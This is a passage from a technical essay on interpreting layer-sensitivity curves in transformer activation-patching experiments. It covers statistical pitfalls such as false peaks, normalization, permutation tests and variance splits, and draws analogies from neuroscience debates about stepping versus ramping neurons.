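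Studies that remove whole layers often find flat curves. In LLaMA-2-7B, a 32-layer model, *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing any one of 21 layers, out of 31 tested, raises perplexity by less than 0.5. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. But small effects don't prove redundancy, because each layer might make a small contribution that no other layer can replace.

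Removing several layers together gives some indication of whether they back each other up. If they do, the joint damage should greatly exceed the sum of the separate damages. In a 24-layer model, *No Free Swap* (2026) found that skipping layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1%, skipping layer 15 raised it by 5.4%, and skipping both raised it by 11.8%. This is only slightly above the sum of 10.5%, so these layers look more like separate contributors than backups for each other.

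*Accordion* (2026) found the opposite pattern in a model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of three adjacent layers together did only 15–33% as much harm as the three separate removals added up, compared with 96–103% for layers spaced apart. In all four adjacent groups, removing all three second passes did less harm than removing one did on average. This could be because neighbouring layers correct each other, as Patrawala and colleagues found. Removing one layer would then leave its neighbour correcting something that is no longer there. But *Accordion* doesn't identify the mechanism.

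Redundancy also depends on the architecture. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 400 million parameters with ten designs. In 32-layer versions, they skipped one layer and measured how much each later layer's update changed. In the standard design, about 1% of layer pairs in the last three quarters of the network showed a strong dependence, compared with about 16% in a design that gives each layer direct access to all earlier outputs. Swapping two layers changed the loss by more than 15% for about 8% of pairs in the standard design and 46% in the other.

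*Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that the set of layers that looked dispensable also changed with the data and the objective used to select them. Some computations may have no strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the main circuit for distinguishing living from non-living things in four models and found no strong, compact replacement, though the search could have missed a more diffuse one.

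### Divided labour

With divided labour, each layer computes part of the result and no layer can compute all of it. The computation really is distributed, but its sensitivity curves depend on how the parts combine.

If three layers each add a third of the answer's score, removing one loses a third and restoring one recovers a third, so both curves have low plateaus. If the answer requires all three layers at once, as with an AND gate, removing any one destroys it and restoring only one recovers nothing. The removal curve then has a high plateau and the restoration curve is flat at zero, the reverse of what redundancy produces. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) combines the two interventions because both detect layers whose contributions add up, but only removal detects layers that are all necessary, and only restoration detects layers that are interchangeable.

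Layers that work in sequence can also produce a plateau. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Removing either destroys the answer. Restoring the head alone does nothing, because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron is enough, because its clean output already includes the head's contribution. A chain of necessary steps can therefore give a broad removal curve and a restoration curve that peaks at the last step.

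Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that simple addition can also look like redundancy. Suppose that two layers each add 2 to the right answer's score on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and that the model answers correctly when the total is positive. The totals are 4 and −2. Restoring one layer's clean output in the corrupted run gives 2 − 1 = 1, so the answer becomes correct. Zeroing one layer in the clean run leaves 2, so the answer stays correct. If we look only at whether the answer changes, each layer seems sufficient and neither seems necessary, although the model has no backup or repair mechanism. Measured by score, restoring one layer closes only half of the gap between −2 and 4.

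### Several peaks in one prompt

A single prompt may have several sharp peaks because the model performs different steps at different depths, as it does in the middle and late layers when recalling facts. Some peaks have little to do with the task. Zhang and Nanda point out that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task, which raises the first few values of a windowed curve.

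If all prompts have peaks at the same depths, averaging keeps the peaks separate, but a wide window can still join them. With a window of six layers, two equally high one-layer peaks six layers apart become one flat top twelve layers wide. A window of three layers leaves a gap between them.

### Saturation of the output measure

Some measures, such as probability, level off once the model is confident. Suppose only two answers are possible and restoration at five neighbouring layers gives logit differences of 3, 5, 9, 5 and 3. These have a clear peak, but the corresponding probabilities of the right answer (0.953, 0.993, 1.000, 0.993 and 0.953) look like a plateau.

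Heimersheim and Nanda show the effect in GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's location. The logarithm of the right answer's probability levels off after layer 17 and the probability after layer 18, even though the model's preference can keep growing. They also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. Measures that count only right and wrong answers are even coarser.

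A curve can also look flat near zero because the measured probability is already too low to fall much further. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 under the corrupted prompt, so no patch could lower the average by more than 0.03. Their test then missed one of the two heads known to work against the right answer.

Logit difference has no such limits, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can rise when a patch only damages the model. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer usually has the higher logit, so anything that disrupts the model may reduce that lead. In the first section's Eiffel Tower example (5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted one), a patch that makes the two logits equal gives 0, which counts as recovering 3/8 of the gap. If patches at ten layers all disrupt the model like this, the curve has a plateau at 0.375 even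 though no layer restores the right information. Checking the two logits separately shows whether the right answer's logit rose.

The network's response can level off too. Ahmad and colleagues found that it stayed linear only up to a full switch to the opposite activation. Very strong interventions can therefore have similar effects at several layers even if the output measure doesn't saturate.

### Averaging over tokens and prompts

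A prompt's curve is sometimes already an average over token positions. If information sits at one token until layer 13 and at another from then on, each position shows effects in its own range of layers, but the average over the two is flat. The flat curve for TabPFN came from patching everything at once. When Gupta and colleagues patched the attention output for one group of table entries at a time, the entries with the corrupted input dominated in layers 0–4. Recovery at the label was near zero in the early layers but reached about 100% at the last layer, 17.

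Taking the largest effect across tokens at each layer, instead of the average, has the same problem. Hase and colleagues do this to get one curve per fact. If a prompt has a strong middle-layer effect at the subject and a strong late-layer effect at the last token, its curve covers both regions, even though the effects occur at different tokens.

Averages can also include prompts on which the intervention has little or no effect. If the effect is exactly zero, these prompts lower the curve without changing its shape. In practice, the intervention may cause a little damage at every layer. Suppose this background is 0.05 in every prompt, and one prompt in ten also reaches 0.5 at layer 15. The peak in those prompts is ten times the background, but the average at layer 15 is only 0.095, less than twice the background, so noise could easily hide it.

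Sometimes there is hardly any effect to locate. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) studied how Mistral-7B predicts the survey answers of different demographic groups. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error on average. There was therefore little effect to find in the later sweep, which patched all 32 attention heads in one layer at a time across the 32 layers. Robbani notes that single-layer patches can't rule out redundant encoding, but we would expect a flat curve here even without redundancy.

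*Semantic Gravity Wells* reports opposite effects that would partly cancel in an average. Restoring the late residual stream raised the forbidden word's probability when the model had obeyed the instruction, but lowered it when the model had disobeyed, by up to 0.15 at layer 24.

### Predictions for each cause

The entries in the table apply to patching a layer's output at one token, unless another method is listed. Several causes can occur together.

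| Cause | Curve of a single prompt | Removal against restoration | Effect of a narrower window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered peaks | One sharp peak, at a depth that differs between prompts | Usually a peak in both | Each prompt's peak gets sharper, but the average stays broad |
| Wide window | Flat top about as wide as the window | Flat top in both | The top shrinks with the window |
| Persistence (whole residual stream patched) | Step, or a block between arrival and departure | Similar step or block in both | Little change; patching one layer's output gives a peak |
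| Redundant layers | High plateau under restoration, near zero under removal | Restoration much stronger | Restoration stays high; removal falls once the window no longer covers all the redundant layers |
| Self-repair by a dormant backup | Peak at the main component under restoration, low under removal | Restoration stronger at the main component | Removal weakens once the window no longer covers the backup |
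| Divided labour, parts add up | Low, broad plateau | Similar in both | Height falls roughly in proportion to the window; breadth remains |
| Divided labour, all parts necessary | High plateau under removal | Removal stronger; restoration near zero, or a peak at the last step of a chain | Removal stays high; restoration falls if the window no longer covers all necessary parts |
| Several peaks in one prompt | Separate peaks at different depths | Peaks in both, possibly of different heights | A merged plateau splits into peaks |
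| Saturation | Flat top in probability, peak in logit difference | Restoration may hit the ceiling while removal shows too little | A peak may reappear as effects drop below the ceiling |
| Averaging over tokens | Flat after averaging, with separate peaks or blocks at each token | Depends on what happens at each token | The pooled plateau may remain |
| Many unaffected prompts | Flat for most prompts, with clear peaks in a few | Weak in both for most prompts | The average stays low |

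## Measuring the curve of a single prompt

To tell scattered peaks from a distributed computation, a researcher needs to know where each prompt's curve peaks. This is harder to measure than it looks, because even a flat curve has a highest layer, and small measurement errors can determine which layer that is.

### What counts as a repeat

To test how reliable a patching measurement is by repeating it, a researcher has to change something that shouldn't affect the result. Running the same patch on the same two prompts again isn't a useful test, because the model computes the same numbers apart from tiny rounding differences.

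The corruption noise is the simplest thing to change. Meng and colleagues, for example, used ten noise draws per prompt. The prompt, the clean run and the right answer stay the same from draw to draw, so differences between the ten curves are measurement error, which averaging reduces. Suppose a prompt from the 32-layer example has an effect of 1 at its peak and 0.607 one layer away, and each layer's measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. A given neighbour then has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the true peak with a single draw, and about a 0.2% chance with the average of ten.

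Some variation between draws affects all layers together. A draw that damages the model more leaves more to restore, which makes the whole curve taller without moving its peak. Error bars for each layer include this shared variation, so two layers' bars can overlap even if one layer has a larger effect than the other in every draw. It is better to compare the layers by subtracting one's effect from the other's within each draw and measuring how much the difference varies.

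If the output measure depends on text that the model samples at random, as in many steering experiments, new samples are repeats too.

Studies that replace the subject instead of adding noise can repeat the measurement with other counterfactual prompts. In the Eiffel Tower example, the Brandenburg Gate could replace the Colosseum. This changes more than a new noise draw does, because patching reveals only information that differs between the clean and the corrupted prompt. Two landmarks differ mainly in location, but a landmark and a company also differ in kind, so layers that process this difference may also show an effect. Counterfactual prompts therefore work as repeats only if they differ from the clean prompt in the same way.

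Paraphrases change the most, because a new wording may lead the model to compute the answer differently. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, present a tool for tracing and editing facts and use it on GPT-2 XL. They traced the Eiffel Tower's location under three wordings:

| Prompt | Layer with the strongest effect |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
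| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, the trace pointed to layer 18 with one wording and layer 14 with two others. In two of the three prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten most likely next tokens when Benz and colleagues decoded the residual stream at layer 2 or 3. They attribute this to a simple association with the word "downtown". The early prediction disappeared when they moved that word to the start of the sentence, but the trace still pointed to layer 14. They conclude that the traces tend to point to the same region but not the same layer, and that the variation needs deeper investigation.

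These examples don't show whether the wording moved the peak. Benz and colleagues report only the winning layer for each wording, and a broad, noisy peak could win at layer 12 in one run and at layer 20 in the next. To find out, a researcher could trace each wording with $R$ noise draws and average the $R$ peak depths. The variance of these averages between wordings is then

$$\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{R},$$

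where $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ is the variance of the peak depth between draws of the same wording. The three Eiffel Tower depths have a standard deviation of four layers. If draws of a single wording scattered just as widely, then noise alone could explain the result.

If the wording moves the peak, averaging over paraphrases brings back the original problem. Narrow peaks at layers 12, 16 and 20 would average into three low bumps, and peaks from a dozen more wordings could fill the gaps and produce a plateau for a single fact. So it is safer to treat each wording as a separate prompt, with its own noise draws, and to average over wordings only if their curves agree.

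### Prompts with a small total effect

Dividing a curve by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs puts prompts on a common scale, but the result is unstable when the gap is close to zero. Robbani gives an example from the study of simulated survey answers. For groups defined by religion and party, patching the attention heads of layer 11 moved the predictions 0.0034 closer to the other group's real answers, while replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved them only 0.0020 closer. The patch therefore recovered 170% of the available effect. But the patch's shift was not statistically significant, and dividing it by such a small number made it look large.

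Normalizing a single curve changes its height but not its peak depth, because every layer has the same divisor. The peak can move if the researcher normalizes each repeat first and then takes the average. Here are two noise draws for one prompt:

| | Gap | Effect at layer 12 | Effect at layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw A | 4.0 | 2.0 (50%) | 0.4 (10%) |
| Draw B | 0.2 | 0.1 (50%) | 0.3 (150%) |
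| Average of the two percentages | | 50% | 80% |
| Total effect divided by total gap | 4.2 | 2.1 (50%) | 0.7 (17%) |

Averaging the percentages puts the peak at layer 18, entirely because of one draw that barely affected the model. Dividing the total effect by the total gap instead weights each draw in proportion to its gap, and the peak stays at layer 12.

Another protection is a floor, a minimum gap below which the researcher discards the prompt. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) set two floors in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*. They kept a fact only if the model preferred the right answer to a wrong one by at least 1.0 logits, and if noise on the subject reduced this preference by at least 0.5 logits. To find 256 usable facts for each model, they had to go through 390 facts for one model and 581 for another. They also repeated the study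 with both floors halved and 512 facts per model, and the main pattern held.

The right floor for the gap depends on the measure, since 0.5 is a small change in logits but a very large one in probability. One way to set it is to estimate the gap's standard error $s$ from repeats. The relative error in the scale of the normalized curve is about $s$ divided by the gap, so requiring a gap of at least $5s$ keeps this error to at most about 20%.

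It's best to use separate noise draws for the filter and the curve. Lu and colleagues used a single draw per fact for both. A fact with a typical drop of 0.4 would pass the filter if its one draw was unusually damaging, so the measured gaps for borderline facts tend to be too large. A floor also limits the conclusions to prompts where the model is fairly confident and the corruption works, so a study should report how many prompts it discarded.

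A large gap doesn't guarantee a clear peak. The removal curve of redundant layers, for example, is close to flat, and its highest point may be noise.

### False peaks in flat curves

Suppose the true effect is the same at 12 layers, and each measurement has independent, bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 12 values is on average

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 12\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{11}\,dx \approx 1.63$$

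above the true effect. Here $\varphi(x)$ is the probability density of the noise at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a layer's noise is below $x$. The product covers the case in which one of the 12 layers has the value $x$ and the other 11 are all lower. With 32 layers, the average maximum is about 2.07.

Suppose a computation is distributed, so that every prompt has an effect of 0.21 at each layer from 10 to 21. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest measured effect for a prompt will average about 0.37. It is equally likely to occur at any of the 12 layers, so over many prompts, about one twelfth will seem to peak at each. The 32-layer example had the same distribution of peak depths, but its peaks were real. A researcher who looked only at a histogram of peak depths would therefore wrongly conclude that the plateau in the distributed case was an aggregation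 artifact.

A reader could spot the mistake from the heights, because the real peaks in that example reach 1. But many plots scale each curve to its own maximum, which hides the difference in height. Shifting the curves so that their measured peaks coincide also creates a false peak, because it aligns the curves' largest errors.

Averaging more repeats shrinks the false peaks. If the 0.1 is the noise of a single draw, averaging 25 draws reduces it to 0.02, and the highest layer then exceeds the true effect by only about 0.03 on average. But the peak is still equally likely to fall at any of the 12 layers, so the histogram of peak depths doesn't change. Windowed patching also tends to make the errors of different layers positively correlated, which lowers false peaks because the maximum is taken over effectively fewer independent values.

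### Choosing the peak on half the repeats

To avoid this bias, a researcher can split the repeats into two halves, find the highest layer in one half, and measure the effect at that layer in the other. If each half's average has noise of 0.1, a flat curve at 0.21 gives a peak of about 0.37 in the first half, but the same layer averages 0.21 in the second. A real peak stays high in both halves. The researcher can then swap the halves and average the two results to use all the data.

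The second measurement is an unbiased estimate of the effect at the chosen layer. If the first half led to the wrong layer, this estimate will be lower than the true peak, so the method tends to understate peaks rather than produce false ones.

The two halves also show whether the peak depth is stable. If the curve is flat over 12 layers and the noise is independent, both halves peak at the same layer in 8% of cases and within one layer of each other in 24%. Much higher rates across prompts would be evidence that the peak depths are real.

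Neuroscientists use this method when they sort neurons by the time of their peak activity. If they use the same trials to sort the neurons and plot their activity, even pure noise produces a diagonal band. To avoid this, Zhang and Zador (2023) sorted neurons by their peak times on even-numbered trials and plotted their activity on odd-numbered ones.

Robbani's search for the best of 1,024 attention heads shows how large the bias can be. Each head's score was the correlation between two sets of distances between demographic groups, one from the head's output and one from the groups' real survey answers. For groups defined by age and party, the best head scored 0.74, but when Robbani chose the head on part of the data and scored it on the rest, it scored 0.59 to 0.63. For race and religion, the score fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32. The choice of head was also unstable, as no head ranked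 first in more than 22 of 200 random splits, compared with 87 for the top head for religion and party. The best head's score for race and religion also varied from 0.16 to 0.45 depending on the wording of the prompt.

Lu and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. They restored the clean output of one layer's experts at the last token and measured how much of the preference for the right answer came back. They split their data by fact instead of by repeat, choosing the best layer on 128 facts and testing it on another 128.

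Lu and colleagues chose layer 44 of the 48 layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. It was also the best layer on the new facts, with an effect of 0.901 logits, compared with 0.592 for the next best. In the 32-layer Mixtral-8x7B they chose layer 19, but layer 21 was slightly stronger on the new facts, at 0.496 compared with 0.457. The confidence interval for layer 19 runs from 0.331 to 0.579, so the difference may well be due to chance. They therefore treat layer 19 as part of a broader middle band.

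This kind of split tests the peak of the averaged curve. It can't show whether each fact in Mixtral depends on the whole band or whether some facts peak at layer 19 and others at layer 21. To find out, Lu and colleagues would need to split repeated noise draws for each fact, but they had only one draw per fact, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

### Testing the highest layer against chance

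Measuring the peak on held-out repeats gives its height. A permutation test gives the probability that a flat curve would produce such a high peak by chance. First subtract from each repeat its own mean over the $L$ layers of the plateau:

$$c_r(l) = S_r(l) - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k} S_r(k).$$

If the true curve is flat, these values are noise around zero. To test this, we divide their average at each layer by its standard error and call the largest result $T$. We then select repeats at random, reverse the signs of all their values, and recompute the largest result. We do this for many selections, including the one that reverses nothing. The p-value is the share of selections that give a result at least as large as $T$.

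Every reversal includes the same layers, so the test accounts for choosing the highest one. Reversing a whole repeat at once also preserves any correlation between the errors of different layers. The test assumes that errors in either direction are equally likely. It also needs enough repeats, because with four there are only 16 ways to choose the signs, and the p-value can't be lower than 0.0625. The minimum falls to 0.031 with five repeats and 0.001 with ten.

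The test should cover only the layers of the plateau. Across the whole model, a broad block of sensitive layers could give a significant result even without a sharp peak, because it differs from the insensitive layers on either side. A non-significant result doesn't show that the curve is flat, because the repeats may be too few or too noisy to reveal a real peak.

Robbani used a test of this kind to look for the layer at which a person's demographic identity affects the model's answers. The sweep covered 32 layers and six types of demographic group. For each type, Robbani patched activations between 12 pairs of groups on 20 questions per pair, for a total of 240 items. Robbani compared each layer with a randomly chosen one, so a layer stood out only if patching it did better than patching an arbitrary layer.

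When Robbani treated the 240 items as independent, four of the six types had a significant peak after correction for choosing among 32 layers. But questions about the same pair of groups are not independent, because they share whatever is peculiar to that pair. When Robbani averaged over the questions first and reversed the signs of the 12 pairs, no type had a significant peak. The lowest p-value was 0.066, for groups defined by race and political ideology, up from 0.0005. For race and religion, the peak moved from layer 1 to layer 8.

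The same mistake is possible with a single prompt. Ten noise draws for each of three wordings give 30 curves, but only three independent observations of how the peak depends on wording. A test that treats all 30 curves as independent may find a significant peak that is specific to those three wordings.

Choosing the layer in advance makes the test more sensitive. Robbani had already chosen layer 11 based on the attention-head scores. At that layer, the p-value for race and political ideology was 0.0020, compared with 0.066 from the search over all 32 layers, although layer 11 had the highest value in both analyses. A researcher with a definite hypothesis can test a single layer and keep the search for exploration, as long as the hypothesis doesn't come from the same data.

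### Ramps and steps in decision neurons

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem in a long dispute over how single neurons behave during a decision. In the lateral intraparietal area of a monkey's brain, the average firing rate of many neurons ramps up or down while the animal judges which way a cloud of dots is moving. This ramp is usually explained as neurons gradually accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold, but single jumps in firing rate at different times would produce the same average.

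Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 such neurons. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows a random walk with a steady drift until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, it jumps from a starting level to a high or a low one. The stepping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. When Latimer and colleagues aligned the trials by their estimated step times, the average rate was nearly constant before and after the step. They noted that this alone couldn't rule out ramps, so they relied on the model comparison.

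Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”*, objected that the comparison was unfair because the jump in the stepping model could occur at any point in a trial, whereas the ramp in the ramping model had to start at a fixed time. They estimated that the monkey used evidence for only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of trials that lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the accumulation could have started at different times.

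They also cited experiments in which the evidence arrived as a sequence of shapes, and each shape produced a graded change in the neurons' firing rates. If each neuron stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect, because the neuron would often have stepped already. But the effect didn't diminish with later shapes. Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in *Response to Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex”* that they had claimed only that steps gave a better statistical description of most of the neurons they studied.

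Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, then found a more specific flaw. The ramping model had an upper bound but no lower one, so on trials with strong evidence against a neuron's preferred direction, the predicted firing rate fell almost to zero. Real neurons level off at about 10 spikes per second on these trials. Zylberberg and Shadlen simulated neurons that followed the ramping model exactly, and the comparison correctly favoured ramps in all but one dataset. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same kind of simulation, the comparison strongly favoured steps, though the neurons still ramped.

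Layer-sensitivity curves can present a similar problem. Suppose a researcher fits each prompt's curve with two models, a narrow bump on an adjustable background and a wide block that is zero outside its edges. If patching does slight damage at every layer, the bump may fit better even when the true effect is wide, because only the bump model allows for a background. It therefore makes sense to test the procedure first on simulated curves of both shapes, with the same noise and background as the real ones.

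In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, Zoltowski (2019) gave the ramping model a minimum firing rate and a more flexible link between accumulated evidence and firing rate. With these changes, the ramping model accounted for about as many neurons as the stepping model. But for many neurons, the best-fitting random walk was so erratic that ramps became harder to distinguish from steps.

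In the study of dopamine signals mentioned earlier, where single-trial fits were just as evenly split, Hamilos and colleagues (2021) ran three further tests on their recordings from mice, all of which favoured ramps:

- A step crosses low and high thresholds at the same moment, so the choice of threshold shouldn't affect how the crossing time relates to the time of the movement. In the mice, this relationship became steeper as the threshold rose, with a slope of 0.46 for a low threshold and 0.82 for a high one.
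- Lining up trials by their estimated step times should produce a clean step in the average. It produced a brief spike on top of a gradual ramp.
- If trials step at different times, the variance between them should be greatest when half have stepped. Instead, it fell steadily until the movement.

The difficulty is partly that a single trial contains little information. *Movement controls bias decision-signal estimates across the brain* used simulations to measure how often a model comparison identifies the right type of neuron. With 40 trials at 20 spikes per second, it was right 68% of the time under ideal noise, compared with 50% for guessing. Reaching 80% took about 160 trials, or 320 with realistic noise. As the random walk became noisier, the comparison still classified steps correctly but increasingly misclassified ramps as steps. Interpretability researchers have an advantage because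 they can run a model on the same prompt with as many noise draws as their compute allows, whereas a monkey makes each decision only once.

Latimer and colleagues had already suggested recording many neurons at once, which gives far more information about each trial. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, did this with up to 203 neurons in two monkeys and combined the neurons' activity into one signal per trial. These signals wandered up and down and drifted apart over time, as expected from a random walk with drift, while their averages were smooth ramps. One method weighted the neurons to best reproduce a ramp, which risks circularity, but two methods that didn't assume a ramp gave similar signals. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, describe the result as further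 evidence for gradual accumulation.

Steinemann and colleagues also found that the variance between trials grew with time and that the correlations between different moments closely matched those of a random walk. On their own, these two checks can't exclude steps. Suppose a signal stays at 0 until a random time $\tau$ and then jumps to +1 or −1 with equal probability. For two moments $s < t$, the covariance is

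$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(x(s), x(t)\big) = P(\tau \le s),$$

because the product of the two values is 1 if the jump came before $s$ and 0 otherwise. If $\tau$ is equally likely to be any time in the trial, this grows in proportion to $s$, just as it does for a random walk without drift. The stronger evidence against a single step is the shape of the individual signals, which change many times instead of moving from one constant level to another.

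Even this evidence concerns only the population as a whole. A combined signal in effect averages over neurons, so it could change gradually even if each neuron jumped at a different moment within the same trial, a possibility Latimer and colleagues had raised in 2015. The same applies to a layer's output, which combines many attention heads and MLP neurons.

Gradual accumulation remains the standard model for this brain area, and *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (So, Zylberberg and Shadlen, 2026) starts from it. But a single trial may include both gradual and sudden changes. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) models neurons that accumulate evidence gradually until it reaches a bound, then all switch at once to a different way of representing the decision.

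## Separating within-prompt width from between-prompt spread

Once each prompt has a reliable curve, a short calculation shows how much of the averaged curve's width comes from wide individual curves and how much from curves centred at different depths. The calculation uses each whole curve instead of just the layer where it peaks, so false peaks affect it much less than they affect a histogram of peak depths.

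### Splitting the variance

Assume for now that no effect is negative, and treat each curve as a set of weights over layers. For prompt $i$, the total effect, centre and squared width are

$$A_i = \sum_l S_i(l), \qquad c_i = \sum_l l\,\frac{S_i(l)}{A_i}, \qquad v_i = \sum_l (l-c_i)^2\,\frac{S_i(l)}{A_i}.$$

The averaged curve, scaled to add up to 1, is a mixture of the prompts' weights in which prompt $i$ counts in proportion to its total effect, $\pi_i = A_i / \sum_j A_j$. If $\bar c$ is the centre of the averaged curve, its variance is

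$$V = \sum_i \pi_i v_i + \sum_i \pi_i (c_i - \bar c)^2.$$

Each layer's distance from $\bar c$ is $(l-c_i) + (c_i-\bar c)$. When we square this and average over each curve and then over prompts, the cross term disappears because the distances from a curve's own centre average to zero. The first squared term becomes the mean within-prompt variance, and the second becomes the variance of the prompts' centres.

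In the 32-layer example, each bump has a variance of 1, and the twelve equally common peak depths have a variance of (12² − 1)/12 = 11.9. The total variance is 12.9, and 92% of it is between prompts. In the rival dataset, every prompt's curve is the plateau itself, so all 12.9 is within prompts.

Ecologists use the same split to ask whether a species eats many things because each animal does or because different animals specialize. Bolnick, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Ecological release from interspecific competition leads to decoupled changes*, kept three-spine stickleback in 20 lake enclosures for 15 days, with or without two competitors, trout and sculpin. Without trout, the population's diet broadened because individuals' diets diverged, while each fish's diet stayed about as broad as before. Without sculpin, individual diets broadened but became more alike, and the population's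 diet did not change significantly in breadth. An averaged layer curve could likewise keep its width even if the curves for individual prompts changed a lot.

The weighting matters when prompts differ in total effect. Suppose half the prompts have the sharp, scattered bumps of the example, with a total effect of 2.5 each, and the other half have a fixed block 12 layers wide and 0.5 high, with a total effect of 6 each. The share of variance that lies between prompts is 29% if prompts are weighted by total effect and 48% if they count equally. The 29% describes the averaged curve, and the 48% describes a typical prompt. *Niche partitioning and individual specialisation in resources and space use*, a study of fur seals, uses equal weights because some animals provided more samples than others. For layer curves, calculating both shares is useful because a large gap between them means that strong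 and weak prompts behave differently.

Measurement noise also affects the split between within-prompt and between-prompt variance. According to *Quantifying individual specialization using tracking data*, the variance within individuals can include measurement error. With layer curves, noise also moves the estimated centres, which adds to the variance between prompts. In the distributed case from the previous section, with an effect of 0.21 at each of 12 layers and noise of 0.1, the centres vary by only about 0.23 (variance) because of noise, compared with 11.9 for the peak depths.

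The remaining bias is easy to remove if there are repeats. Each half of the repeats gives a separate estimate of every prompt's centre. The covariance of the two sets of centres across prompts estimates the true variance between prompts, because independent errors in the two halves don't contribute to it on average. Subtracting this estimate from $V$ gives the variance within prompts.

A researcher can test whether the centres vary between prompts by adapting a null model from Bolnick and colleagues. They simulated fish that all drew prey at random from one common diet, then compared the simulated differences between fish with the real ones. For layer curves, each simulated prompt gets the averaged curve, scaled to the corresponding real prompt's total effect, plus noise resampled from that prompt's repeats. The researcher should attribute the plateau to scatter in the centres only if the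 real between-prompt share is well above the simulated shares.

### Negative effects and curves with two peaks

Large negative values make the weights meaningless, because a curve's total can be close to zero while its individual effects are not. If the negative values are only noise around zero, keeping their signs is best, so that the noise cancels across prompts. If some layers push the output in the opposite direction, the researcher can split each curve into its positive and negative parts and analyse them separately.

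James also lists weighting by absolute value, which turns noise into a positive background. In the 32-layer example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 would add about 0.04 at each layer that has no real effect. This is small compared with the peak of 1, but layers far from the peak count heavily in a variance, so the between-prompt share would fall from 92% to about 13%. A small amount of real damage at every layer would have the same result. The researcher should estimate the background well away from the plateau and subtract it before computing the variance.

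Curves with two peaks cause a different problem. Suppose each prompt depends on just two layers, six apart, and the first is equally likely to be any layer from 10 to 15. The averaged curve is flat from layer 10 to layer 21. Each prompt's centre lies midway between its two peaks, at a layer that has no effect. Three quarters of the variance falls within prompts, so a reader who looked only at the variance split would wrongly infer a broad computation.

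For types of prey, which have no natural order, Bolnick and colleagues replaced the variance with Shannon entropy. The entropy of a curve with weights $w(l)$ is

$$H = -\sum_l w(l)\ln w(l),$$

and $e^H$ is an effective number of layers. It equals 2 for two equal one-layer peaks, however far apart they are, and 12 for a flat block of 12 layers. The entropy of the averaged curve also splits into a mean within prompts and a remainder due to differences between them. The table compares the four cases.

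| Curves of the individual prompts | Variance within prompts | Variance between prompts | Share between prompts | Effective layers per prompt | Effective layers in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered bumps (32-layer example) | 1.0 | 11.9 | 92% | 4.1 | 13.9 |
| The same plateau in every prompt | 12.9 | 0 | 0% | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Block of 12 layers, shifted by about one layer | 11.9 | 1.0 | 8% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
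| Two one-layer peaks, six layers apart | 9.0 | 2.9 | 24% | 2.0 | 12.0 |

Entropy ignores the distance between layers, so a one-layer peak that moves to the next layer counts as a complete change, even though the variance would barely change. Using both measures compensates for the weakness of each.

### Standard deviations and correlations at plateau layers

The error bars on an averaged curve usually show the standard error of the mean, but the standard deviation is what measures how much the prompts differ. At layer 15 of the example, the mean is 0.21 and the standard deviation is 0.32. With 200 prompts, the standard error is 0.32/√200, or about 0.02, so the error bars are short even though hardly any prompt is near the mean. Plotting the standard deviation as a second band requires no new measurements.

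Part of the standard deviation may be measurement noise, whose variance has to be subtracted. *Stimulus presentation can enhance spiking irregularity across subcortical and cortical regions* describes how this subtraction can fail for neural recordings. An established method subtracts a fixed multiple of the mean spike count as noise. If the true multiple changes during a trial, the estimated variability of the underlying firing rates changes even when the actual variability does not. Noise may also differ between layers, so the researcher should estimate it at each layer from the repeats.

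If each prompt's curve is a step from 0 to 1, the standard deviation across prompts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of prompts that have already stepped. It is zero at both ends of the averaged ramp and 0.5 in the middle. Hamilos and colleagues used this prediction in the variance test described in the previous section. They compared only trials that ended within the same one-second range, because mixing short and long trials would have added further variance.

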